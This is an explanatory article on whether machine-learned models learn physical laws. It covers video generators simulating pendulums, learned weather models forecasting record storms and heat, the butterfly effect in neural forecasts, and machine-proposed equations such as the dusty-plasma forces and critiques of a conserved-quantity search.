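The strongest evidence that the model did not simply memorise videos comes from changing the earthquake partway through, which is the same idea as giving a planet a sudden push. In 24 new cases, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking after six seconds, producing 63 edited versions. Each edited version matches its original for the first six seconds, so a model that just continued a familiar-looking motion would give both the same ending.

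For each edit, the researchers compared the change in the generated motion with the change the equation predicts. They divided the typical error in the change by the typical size of the true change, so a score of zero is perfect. A rollout unaffected by the edit would score above 0.74 every time. Wan scored below 0.5 and changed the motion in the right direction overall on 60 of the 63 edits. SANA met both criteria on only 27, and the other four models met them on 53 to 63.

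### A missing law or a wrong state?

Given a single picture of a lamp at 60°, with no shaking, Hunyuan and Helios generated lamps that stayed still in all 40 releases from this angle, whereas a real lamp would swing down. Other models shrank the swing, kept its period constant or shortened the period. Only Wan reproduced the longer period of a wide swing from a single frame, and only in three of four repetitions with different random noise.

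Hunyuan had learned something about pendulums, although these videos alone suggest otherwise. When it received two seconds of true motion ending in the same position, its simulated pendulum swung at once, and the period lengthened with amplitude. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* therefore distinguishes three abilities: following the law, working out the starting state from the pictures, and carrying the state forward through a rollout. Hunyuan could follow the law but failed to work out the starting state.

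A single frame shows a position but no velocity, and every training video began with the lamp at rest below its support. When the lamp was released from 10° or 20°, close to that position, it swung in at least 78 of 80 releases for each of the six models. The frozen lamp may also be an example of the imitation that Kang and colleagues found. In the training videos, a lamp in the first frame didn't move until the ceiling did, and in this test the ceiling never moved. Under either explanation, the model could still follow the law when given frames that show the lamp moving.

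Other generators also do better with more than one frame. In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave generators frames from real recordings of pendulums, falling objects and collisions. They scored the results partly by whether quantities such as energy stayed constant. Models that received several frames scored up to 0.59, compared with 0.50 for those that received one, while the real recordings scored at least 0.90. Some models often produced an object that did not move.

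Most of the error in the earthquake videos came from failures in the third ability, carrying the state forward. Replacing each window's starting frames with true ones removed 61–76% of the sideways error after the first two seconds. Repeating the last true frame in place of the others, which gave the right position but no motion, made the error about ten times as large. The models were therefore using the motion in the preceding frames and not just the latest frame.

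Step length also affected the results, as in the step-size test for neural differential equations. Keeping fewer new frames from each of Wan's windows before starting the next raised the estimated friction by up to a factor of two. The period was still longer at wide angles at every step length, so the higher friction estimate reflected an error in carrying the motion forward rather than a loss of the period's dependence on angle.

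### Lengths outside the training range

The training lamps had equivalent lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The researchers also tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, and inferred the length that would produce each generated swing. If the models were imitating the nearest training example, the inferred lengths would stay within the training range. For Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, the inferred lengths fell outside that range on the correct side in every case. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3%, which corresponds to an error of about 3% in the period.

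The models took the length from the picture and almost ignored the numerical inputs. Switching between the numbers for a short and a long lamp should have changed the period by 17%, but it changed Wan's by a median of 0.31%. Every training picture came with the right numbers, so the models could learn to predict the motion without using both. Relying on the picture helped when two or three lamps hung side by side, because each swung at its own period even though the model received only one set of numbers. It would be a drawback for an engineer who wanted to test a longer rod by typing in a new length.

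The researchers also trained two models without a pretrained generator on the same lamp videos. Their errors in ordinary validation cases were only about half of Wan's, and both reproduced the longer period at wide angles when given two seconds of true motion. They did much worse outside the training conditions. When they were given only a single frame of a lamp released from 45° or 60°, the lamp lost its shape. Their fitted lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan. When given three lamps, both models merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp was in every training video.

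### The impacts of a rocking block

In an extension of the study, a single version of Wan learned the motion of the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks from edge to edge when the floor shakes. For the double pendulum, the model again needed earlier motion as input. When it started from a single frame, the pendulum's faster mode of swinging stopped within about two seconds in the predicted video, but that mode continued when the model started from two seconds of true motion.

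The model had more trouble with the block. In the generated videos, the block lifted off the floor at about the right time, and larger rocking motions took longer, as they should. But a real block loses rotational speed each time it hits the floor, and the generated block lost only 31% as much as it should have. If each real impact removed 10% of the speed, the real block would have 35% of its original speed left after ten impacts, while the generated one would have 73%.

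The way the generator compresses video does not explain the missing impact, because compressing and restoring the true videos preserved the full drop in speed. Starting each window from true frames reduced the block's total error by about a fifth, but the predictions still lacked part of the law, with a drop in speed less than half the correct size. In contrast, removing some of the lamp model's add-on components increased its error but preserved all three effects. The researchers suggest that impacts are harder to learn because they are so brief, whereas the pendulum's longer period affects every swing.

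### Do the two studies disagree?

The studies reach opposite-sounding conclusions, but their training and tests were very different.

| | Kang and colleagues | *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Existing video generators |
| Training videos | 30,000 to 3 million | 5,206 |
| Input | Three frames | One frame or two seconds of video, plus the ceiling's motion |
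| Farthest test of a physical quantity | Speeds up to 50% above the training range | Lengths about 15% outside the training range |
| Main score | Error in speed | Whether the motion is closer to the law than to a simpler approximation |

The two studies' results largely agree for models trained from scratch, which fitted familiar videos closely but often failed outside the training conditions. The newer study contradicts only the broader claim that video generators can't learn physical laws from video. It doesn't show that a pretrained generator would pass the older study's tests, which went much further beyond the training data.

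Pretraining is the most likely reason for the better results, but the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of model size. The small version of Wan trained from scratch had as many trainable weights as the add-on components, while the adapted model could also use all of the original generator's frozen weights. Kang and colleagues found that larger models did no better outside the training range, which is evidence against a size effect, but their largest model had under half a billion weights.

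### Generators without special training

The earthquake results apply to generators trained on thousands of similar videos. Without such training, generators perform poorly even on falling objects. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) used several generators to make videos of a ball dropped from a known height h, and calculated gravitational acceleration as 2h/t² from the time t the ball took to land. The averages ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth.

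A generated video has no certain scale or clock, however, so a slow fall might just be a slow-motion video. The researchers therefore dropped two balls from different heights in the same scene. Their falling times should satisfy

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂,

whatever the strength of gravity or the speed of the clock. A ball dropped from four metres should take twice as long as one dropped from one metre. Most generators got this wrong too, and the higher ball typically lagged behind, so slow motion can't be the whole explanation.

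Training an add-on component on 100 clips of single falling balls raised the average gravity in one version of Wan from 1.81 to 6.43. The improvement carried over to pairs of balls and to slopes, neither of which was in the clips. Individual results still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64, so the model had not learned one consistent value.

Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, compared eight video generators on 100 simulated scenes of falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding objects. The models whose frames looked most like the true ones tended to have the least accurate motion, with a correlation of 0.89 between visual similarity and error in the objects' paths. The moving objects fill only a small part of each frame, so a standard measure of visual similarity probably depends little on where they go.

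Path errors were largest for every generator in free fall, which involves only one moving object. They averaged about twice the object's start-to-finish distance or more, whereas an object that stayed hanging in the air would be off by at most about the start-to-finish distance itself. Some of the measured error may come from estimating depth in the generated videos, but the comparison suggests that the paths were very poor.

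Training a version of Wan on 5,000 such scenes reduced its path error by about a fifth, with almost no change in visual similarity. Jain and Wu tested on new objects and backgrounds but used drop heights from the same range as in training, so their test covers unfamiliar appearances more than unfamiliar motion.

### Reading speed and gravity from the networks

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, gave three video generators simulated videos with noise added and fitted linear probes to the generators' internal activity. The probes could read an object's speed, its direction of motion and the strength of gravity, mostly from the small part of the activity that corresponds to the object's place in the picture. For gravity, they did far better than probes applied directly to the networks' input, the compressed video, so the networks had computed something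 that was not easy to read from it. Shifting the internal activity along the probe's direction reversed the motion of a rolling ball, which shows that the network uses this information.

Jain and Wu, however, found that position and contact between objects were easy to read from the activity in their version of Wan, but velocity was not. They probed each object at each moment in realistic scenes with up to four moving objects, whereas many of the videos in the other study showed a single ball rolling at one speed. When they removed the activity that encoded position, the network became much worse at denoising the video, so it was also using that information.

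In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) applied probes to three pretrained generators using the thrown-ball videos from Kang and colleagues. The probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two. These generators could therefore represent the state of a thrown ball without having trained on such videos. But the networks in all these probing experiments received complete videos, and measuring a ball's speed from a video of its whole flight is much easier than predicting the flight from the first few frames. Esmati and colleagues also caution that their probes do not show that a model represents a physical law.

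## Weather models and storms stronger than those in training

Developers can simulate as many swinging lamps as they need to train a video generator, but the atmosphere has only one recorded history, and nobody can rerun it with a stronger hurricane. Conventional forecasts use the well-known laws that govern the atmosphere. They divide the air into grid cells and solve the equations for moving fluid, heat and moisture step by step. Learned weather models are trained on past records to predict the next state without solving these equations. They now match or beat conventional forecasts on most standard scores, and forecasting centres have begun to use them, so people could die if a model fails on an unprecedented storm.

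### Forty years of training data

Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The training data usually start in 1979. The network N takes in the state x of the whole atmosphere (wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at many heights on a global grid) and outputs the state some hours later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

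Longer forecasts are rollouts. Training usually minimises the average error over all places and dates, and the standard scores are averages of the same kind.

Rare storms hardly affect a model's global average error. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error tripled inside cyclones and stayed the same everywhere else, its global average would rise by only about 1%.

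### Removing the strongest storms

The most direct way to test whether a model can forecast storms stronger than those in its training data is to remove the strong storms and retrain it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They judged a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and made five training sets from the weather of 1979–2015.

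| Training set | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly Categories 3–5 |
| Random | An equal number of other moments, so all strong cyclones remain |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Moments with such pressures in that region |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Moments with such pressures in that region |

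The second and third sets each lack a quarter of the data. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. They treat such cyclones as Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from the full networks went below 970 hPa, about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones weakened the storm at first and never took it below 980 hPa. The results for all 20 storms were similar. Networks trained on the random set were about as accurate as the full networks, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in training, the networks trained without strong cyclones weakened it, although the real storm was still strengthening.

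The usual scores did not reveal this. Those networks did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare.

The training set without strong cyclones still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so unfamiliar pressures alone don't explain the failure. Those storms did not help the model with strong tropical cyclones because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

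Strong storms of the right kind in the training data helped even when they came from another ocean. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted that the Western Pacific test storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and did about as well as the full networks on 3 of the 13. The same approach worked in the North Atlantic. This is encouraging because the laws of motion are the same in every ocean, and the networks had to learn that from data. However, what they learned did not carry over to storms stronger than those in training.

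Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation. Above the lowest kilometre or so of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the effects of the curved path and the earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f measures the earth's rotation at that latitude. With a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20° latitude, the surface must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. The ERA5 storms satisfy this relation. FourCastNet's storms violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the full networks did no better than those trained without strong cyclones. A model can therefore forecast a storm's strength fairly well even when its wind and pressure violate this balance. Sun and colleagues point out that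 building the balance into a model might not fix the failure on strong storms.

The researchers expected other learned models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly. That is plausible, but the experiment covers only one model and one kind of storm. Repeating it takes a lot of computation because every network has to be trained from scratch.

### Disturbances unlike any in the record

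A model that fails on strong storms may still have learned a good deal of physics. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave another learned model, Pangu-Weather, four disturbances whose effects theorists know well. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any real day, and changed it in one region. The model would normally start to alter the average state too, so they subtracted that alteration at every step:

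new state = N(state) − [N(average) − average].

The atmosphere then stays exactly as it is unless disturbed, so any change must come from the disturbance. In one of the four tests, Hakim and Masanam also added a little heat at each step. The effects spread outwards from the source, as they would in real air. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training limits how far a network can carry a signal in one step.

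In the hardest test, researchers took a pressure surface at an altitude of about 5.5 kilometres and lowered it by 100 metres over the North Pacific. They changed nothing else, so the resulting low had no accompanying wind.

| Time | Depth of the low | Added wind |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, blowing into the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | About 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
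| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly parallel to the contours of the low |

This matches the theory, in which air starts to flow into the low and the earth's rotation turns it to the right until it circles the low instead of filling it. At the equator, where the rotation has no such effect, the model's wind blew straight at the centre and turned more slowly.

The model also grew Atlantic hurricanes from small areas of low pressure, but only if the initial low was deeper than about 5 hPa. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour, a low that had previously intensified died away instead. No training state had a completely dry atmosphere, so the model can't have copied this outcome from a similar day.

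The agreement is mostly qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam compared the results with published theory and not with the same experiments in a physics-based model. The disturbances also had new shapes but ordinary strength. For example, the method that produced the North Pacific low scales it to about one standard deviation of the local variation. The result is therefore compatible with FourCastNet's failure, since a network could respond correctly to a new pattern of ordinary strength and still fail on disturbances stronger than those in training.

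### Record heat, cold and wind

Pangu-Weather did worse at extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared it and two other learned models, GraphCast and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than in any ERA5 data for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Fewer than one in a thousand of the cases examined were heat records.

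Across all cases, the learned models usually beat HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES beat all three at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records, and their underestimates of heat records grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models can't extrapolate, and they expected newer models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble.

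The main replies came from other academics, not from the models' developers. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, both object that a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low on days chosen because they turned out extreme.

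Suppose the temperature on a certain kind of day follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the mean is always 38°C, but even this forecast is too low by an average of 3.1°C on days that break the record. The average error rises to 4.7°C on days that break the record by more than 2°C, and to 6.6°C on days that break it by more than 4°C, so it grows almost linearly with the margin.

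This explains the pattern in the learned models, but not why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible future. If it were a random draw from the same distribution, it would also average 38°C on the record days and be too low by the same amount. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about which days would be extreme or a warm bias.

Part of HRES's advantage seems to come from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the analysis from which its forecasts start. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated a version of this comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for all the models. For two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records in ERA5, all three learned models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when scored against its own analysis. HRES predicted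 the strength of record winds more accurately with either reference. The evidence against the older learned models is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

### Forecasts of probabilities

Newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows how likely each outcome is. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with those from the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They also included the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction that many weather services use.

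| Ensemble | Improvement in the score for predicting whether a record falls, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles did well, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had expected. But after the simple correction, the physics-based ensemble no longer missed so many records, which means that much of its error came from a bias in how it represents local temperature rather than a deeper failure of its equations.

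Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on records of increasing size. For heat two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations of local variability beyond it. The larger gain came almost entirely from fewer false alarms, and the sample contained only 28 cases of such heat. The physics-based ensemble assigned this extreme heat about eight times the probability that its actual frequency justified. When the heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics-based ones on a measure that covers the whole range of predicted temperatures.

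The evidence from cold extremes is better. In the 203 cases of equally extreme cold, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. For wind, the advantage of most of the learned ensembles shrank or reversed in long-range forecasts of the largest records.

None of this repeats the test FourCastNet failed. A local record isn't necessarily new to a model trained on the whole globe, as Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be normal in Madrid, and FourCastNet could use strong storms from one ocean to predict those in another. GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues mention, may have the same explanation. Testing extrapolation in the newer models would require training them without comparable extremes from anywhere.

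Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and a version of GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference. Apart from this error, the relationship between wind and pressure in the two learned models' forecasts was similar to that in the reference data. Older models, at least, may also be weak at forecasting rare paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on typhoons that turned abruptly.

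### Tiny errors and the butterfly effect

In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold gain in the precision of the initial state extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, each further gain extends it by less, because the smallest errors grow fastest, mostly in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales until they spoil the whole forecast after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

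Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather for the butterfly effect by reducing the uncertainty in the initial state to a thousandth of its usual size. In a detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of such small errors grows about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly from the start, as if better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. With errors of the usual size, the two models roughly agreed.

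Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to six learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect realistically. In some of them, errors grew quickly at first, but the growth was numerical noise spread evenly over the map instead of concentrated in areas of rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this growth disappeared when the same program ran on a different type of processor. These models might have passed a test that measured only how fast errors grew.

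NeuralGCM is a hybrid model in which a conventional solver calculates the large-scale flow of air and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds, rain and radiation. Its failure shows that correct equations for part of a system don't guarantee correct behaviour overall. The fast growth begins in the same processes that the network handles. NeuralGCM's coarse grid doesn't fully explain the failure, because a physics-based model with a similarly coarse grid of 80 kilometres still showed the fast growth.

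Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to training data that leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather consists of separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each one on its own:

| Time step | Growth of tiny errors | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Slow | 9.3 days |
| 1 hour | Fast, somewhat like the butterfly effect | 2.0 days |

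The network that behaved more like the atmosphere gave much worse forecasts. It also needs 24 times as many steps to forecast each day, so accumulated errors probably explain some of the difference. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simple model with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks trained only on the slow variables learn the average effect of the fast motions without the errors that those motions amplify.

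Researchers also trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. One gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Solving the physical equations of the atmosphere backwards fails because friction and mixing then run in reverse and tiny errors grow rapidly. The networks have therefore learned a smoother, more reversible law for large-scale weather, which works well for forecasts but isn't the full law of the atmosphere.

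For now, the unrealistic growth of tiny errors has little effect on forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect starts to dominate only when initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of today's level. The problem matters more when researchers use a learned model to study the atmosphere itself. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) concludes from experiments with GraphCast that accurate initial conditions would allow useful forecasts far beyond two weeks. That may be true, but experiments with a model in which tiny errors don't grow realistically can't establish it.

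### Warmer climates

A warmer climate changes conditions everywhere and permanently, so a model can't rely on having trained on similar weather elsewhere. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and others that found fairly robust short-range forecasts under climate change. But *WIND* (2026), citing the same work, says that in long rollouts, learned models started in a warmer state drift back towards the climate of their training data. FourCastNet similarly weakened storms stronger than those in its training data.

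*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared learned climate models that received the observed sea surface temperatures for 1979–2024. The models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model did, but some underestimated the warming trend, and the models' predictions differed in tests outside the training conditions. Since at most one of several conflicting predictions can be right, this comparison also shows that reproducing the past climate does not guarantee accurate predictions under new conditions.

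One remedy, which Zhang and colleagues suggest along with hybrid models, is to add simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show how to make such storms. They made small changes to the initial state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A network trained on storms like this would no longer have to extrapolate to them, but its forecasts would depend on whether the simulated storms are realistic.

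## Equations proposed by machines when the true law is unknown

Physicists know the laws of pendulums, orbits and the atmosphere, so they can compare a learned model with the known law. When a program proposes an equation for a system whose law is unknown, they can't make that comparison, so trust in the equation depends on what the search assumed and on whether the equation has passed tests it could have failed.

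### A score that every formula passes

In *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) described a program that evolved formulas from motion-tracking data, including recordings of a double pendulum. They reported that it found Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and other laws "without any prior knowledge about physics".

A search for conserved quantities has to avoid useless answers such as f = 7, which is constant for any motion. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a formula f to predict how two measured variables, x and y, change relative to each other. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the score published for systems with more than two variables. It uses two expressions:

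δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy),  δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

The score compares the ratio of the two expressions with the measured dx/dy. But the first expression always equals the second multiplied by dx/dy, so every formula matches perfectly.

For the ball in the bowl with ω = 1, at the moment when x = 3 and v = 4, the position changes at a rate of 4 and the velocity at a rate of −3, so dx/dv is −4/3. For the meaningless formula f = x + 2v, the two expressions are 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 and 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. Their ratio is −4/3, as it would be for almost any other formula. Hillar and Sommer also calculated the score on Schmidt and Lipson's own recording of an oscillator and found that it hardly varied between formulas.

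A flat score can't guide a search, so the program presumably used a different one. Hillar and Sommer suggest that it used the ordinary partial derivatives of f, with a choice of sign. For a position x and its velocity v, one sign gives the condition

v ∂f/∂x + (dv/dt) ∂f/∂v = 0,

which for a single coordinate means that f stays constant along the trajectory. The energy passes, but so does its square or any other function of it. The program's preference for short formulas may explain why it returned the energy itself.

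The other sign gives

(dv/dt) ∂f/∂v = v ∂f/∂x.

For a ball of unit mass with potential energy U(x), the Lagrangian is ½v² − U(x), and the condition becomes dv/dt = −dU/dx. This is Newton's second law, so the right Lagrangian passes. It passes only because the kinetic energy is so simple, however. Suppose a bead slides without friction on a wire bent into the curve "height = x²". Its Lagrangian per unit mass is

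L = ½(1 + 4x²)v² − gx²,

since the bead also moves up and down. The real motion satisfies (1 + 4x²) dv/dt = −4xv² − 2gx, but the score requires +4xv² in place of −4xv². Half a metre from the centre, at 2 metres per second, the real acceleration is −8.9 metres per second squared and the score requires −0.9. The search would reject the correct Lagrangian.

The double pendulum has the same problem, because its kinetic energy depends on the angle between its two arms. Hillar and Sommer think this may be why Schmidt and Lipson found an energy formula for it but no Lagrangian. Hills and colleagues write that the Lagrangians the method can find have a "trivial form", and they note that Schmidt and Lipson left the claim about Lagrangians out of a later paper.

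The program could apparently still find conserved quantities and the simplest Lagrangians, but its score had physics built in. An energy formula also gives less information than a law of motion. For a double pendulum, constant energy gives one equation, while the motion involves two unknown accelerations. A physicist could derive the missing equation by separating kinetic from potential energy, but this requires mechanics that the program was supposed not to need.

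The objection also calls for some caution. The proof about the published score is simple algebra, but Hillar and Sommer had to guess what the program actually computed, and the journal *Science* rejected their comment. The 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* still repeats the original claim that the algorithm worked without prior knowledge of physics.

### One-way forces in a dusty plasma

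A more convincing discovery came from a model whose makers stated their assumptions. A dusty plasma is a gas of ions and electrons that also contains small charged particles, as in Saturn's rings. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied 9 to 18 such particles floating above an electrode in thin argon gas (*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, 2023). PNAS published the study in 2025, and it won one of the journal's annual prizes (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026).

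The particles are negatively charged and mostly repel one another. Ions stream down past them at more than 2 kilometres per second and collect below each particle in a wake that attracts other particles. Nobody had an exact formula for the resulting forces.

The researchers built in Newton's second law for horizontal motion. Each particle's acceleration is the sum of three parts, and a separate neural network learns each one:

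- the push or pull of every other particle, which depends on the horizontal distance between the two, their heights and their sizes;
- the force of the surroundings, which depends on the particle's own position and size;
- the drag of the gas, which is proportional to velocity, with a strength that depends only on size.

Heavier particles float lower, so the model used each particle's average height in place of its unknown size. The researchers did not assume how the force varies with distance, or that two particles push on each other equally. The network that recovered gravity from planetary data did assume equal and opposite forces. That assumption would have prevented the dust model from finding unequal forces between particles.

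Measuring acceleration was difficult because taking differences of noisy positions twice magnifies the noise. The researchers avoided this with a weighting function such as w(t) = (1 − t²)², which is zero at t = −1 and t = 1, as is its slope. Integrating by parts twice gives

∫ (d²x/dt²) w dt = ∫ x (d²w/dt²) dt.

The right-hand side needs only the measured positions and the exact derivatives of w.

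The model's R² for acceleration was above 0.99 in all five experiments on parts of the recordings left out of training. This is one of the milder tests, since the particles and conditions were the same as in training. It also checks only the sum of the three parts. For example, a particle near the edge may always have its neighbours on one side, pushing it outwards while the surroundings push it back. A model could overestimate both forces by the same amount without changing the total.

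To check the parts separately, Yu and colleagues calculated each particle's mass in two ways. The first uses the drag coefficient, which in this experiment is 12.2P/d per second according to a known law for thin gases, where P is the pressure in pascals and d is the diameter in micrometres. At 1 pascal, a coefficient of 0.95 per second gives a diameter of 12.8 micrometres and, with the known density, a mass of about 1.65 nanograms.

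The second way infers mass from the forces between particles. In theory, two particles at equal heights push on each other equally, so the lighter one accelerates more. In one pair, the accelerations differed by a factor of 2.6, which implies that the masses differ by the same factor. Comparison with particles of known size converts these ratios to absolute masses.

The two estimates agreed with each other and with the sizes seen under a microscope. This is a demanding check because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, so a drag coefficient that is 10% too low makes the mass about 37% too high. If the model had assigned some of the drag to the other forces, the two masses would probably have disagreed. The estimates rely on different parts of the model, but they are not completely independent because all three networks trained together on the same recordings.

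In the model, the forces between particles at different heights were far from equal and opposite. When one of two nearly identical particles was 0.15 millimetres higher, it was pushed about twice as hard as the lower one at their closest distance. With a height difference of 0.3 millimetres, the lower particle was attracted to the upper one. Newton's third law still holds once the ions are included, but the model describes only the particles.

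Theory had predicted one-way forces, so the surprises were in the details. To obtain charges, the researchers fitted the learned force between particles at equal heights with a standard formula:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ).

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, A depends on the two charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how far the force reaches. λ varied by almost a factor of three between pairs of small and large particles, although physicists usually assume that it depends only on the plasma. In the fits, charge was proportional to mass raised to a power that ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. In the simplest theory, that power is 1/3.

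These numbers are less certain than the forces. The formula differs from the learned force curve by small but systematic amounts, and the researchers warn that its charges and screening lengths must be interpreted carefully because the wakes affect them too. The trend with pressure comes from only five experiments at three pressures.

### Quantities that only look conserved

Particles with one-way forces can gain energy from the plasma around them, so their own energy isn't conserved. A program that searches such a system for conserved quantities should be able to return nothing, because there may be none to find. Ray (2026) tried to build such a program in *From Data to Laws*.

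A test for conserved quantities can wrongly accept a quantity that varies little relative to its average only because it includes a large constant. For example, take f = 1000 + x, where x is the position in centimetres, measured from the bottom of the bowl, of a ball released at 10 centimetres. The typical variation in x is about 7 centimetres, so f varies by only 0.7% of its average and passes a test that allows 1%, although position is not conserved. Releasing the ball at 5 centimetres reveals the error, because the average of f stays at 1000 while the ball's energy falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

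Ray's program therefore applies two tests. A candidate must vary by less than 1% along a trajectory, and its averages must differ between trajectories by more than ten times its typical variation within one. On the Lorenz system, which has no conserved quantity, the search found a formula that varied by only 0.046% within a trajectory. It failed the second test because the differences between trajectories were 0.16 times the variation within them. The program rejected this formula, but it accepted a false law when run without the second test.

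The second test is a good idea, but its reported record is weaker than it looks. Ray counts four laws found in four systems that have them, and no false laws in five systems that don't. However, one of the five is a double pendulum simulated without friction, which conserves energy. Another is the restricted three-body problem, in which a small object moves near two large ones. In its standard form, it also conserves a quantity called the Jacobi constant. Finding no law in these two systems should therefore count as a miss.

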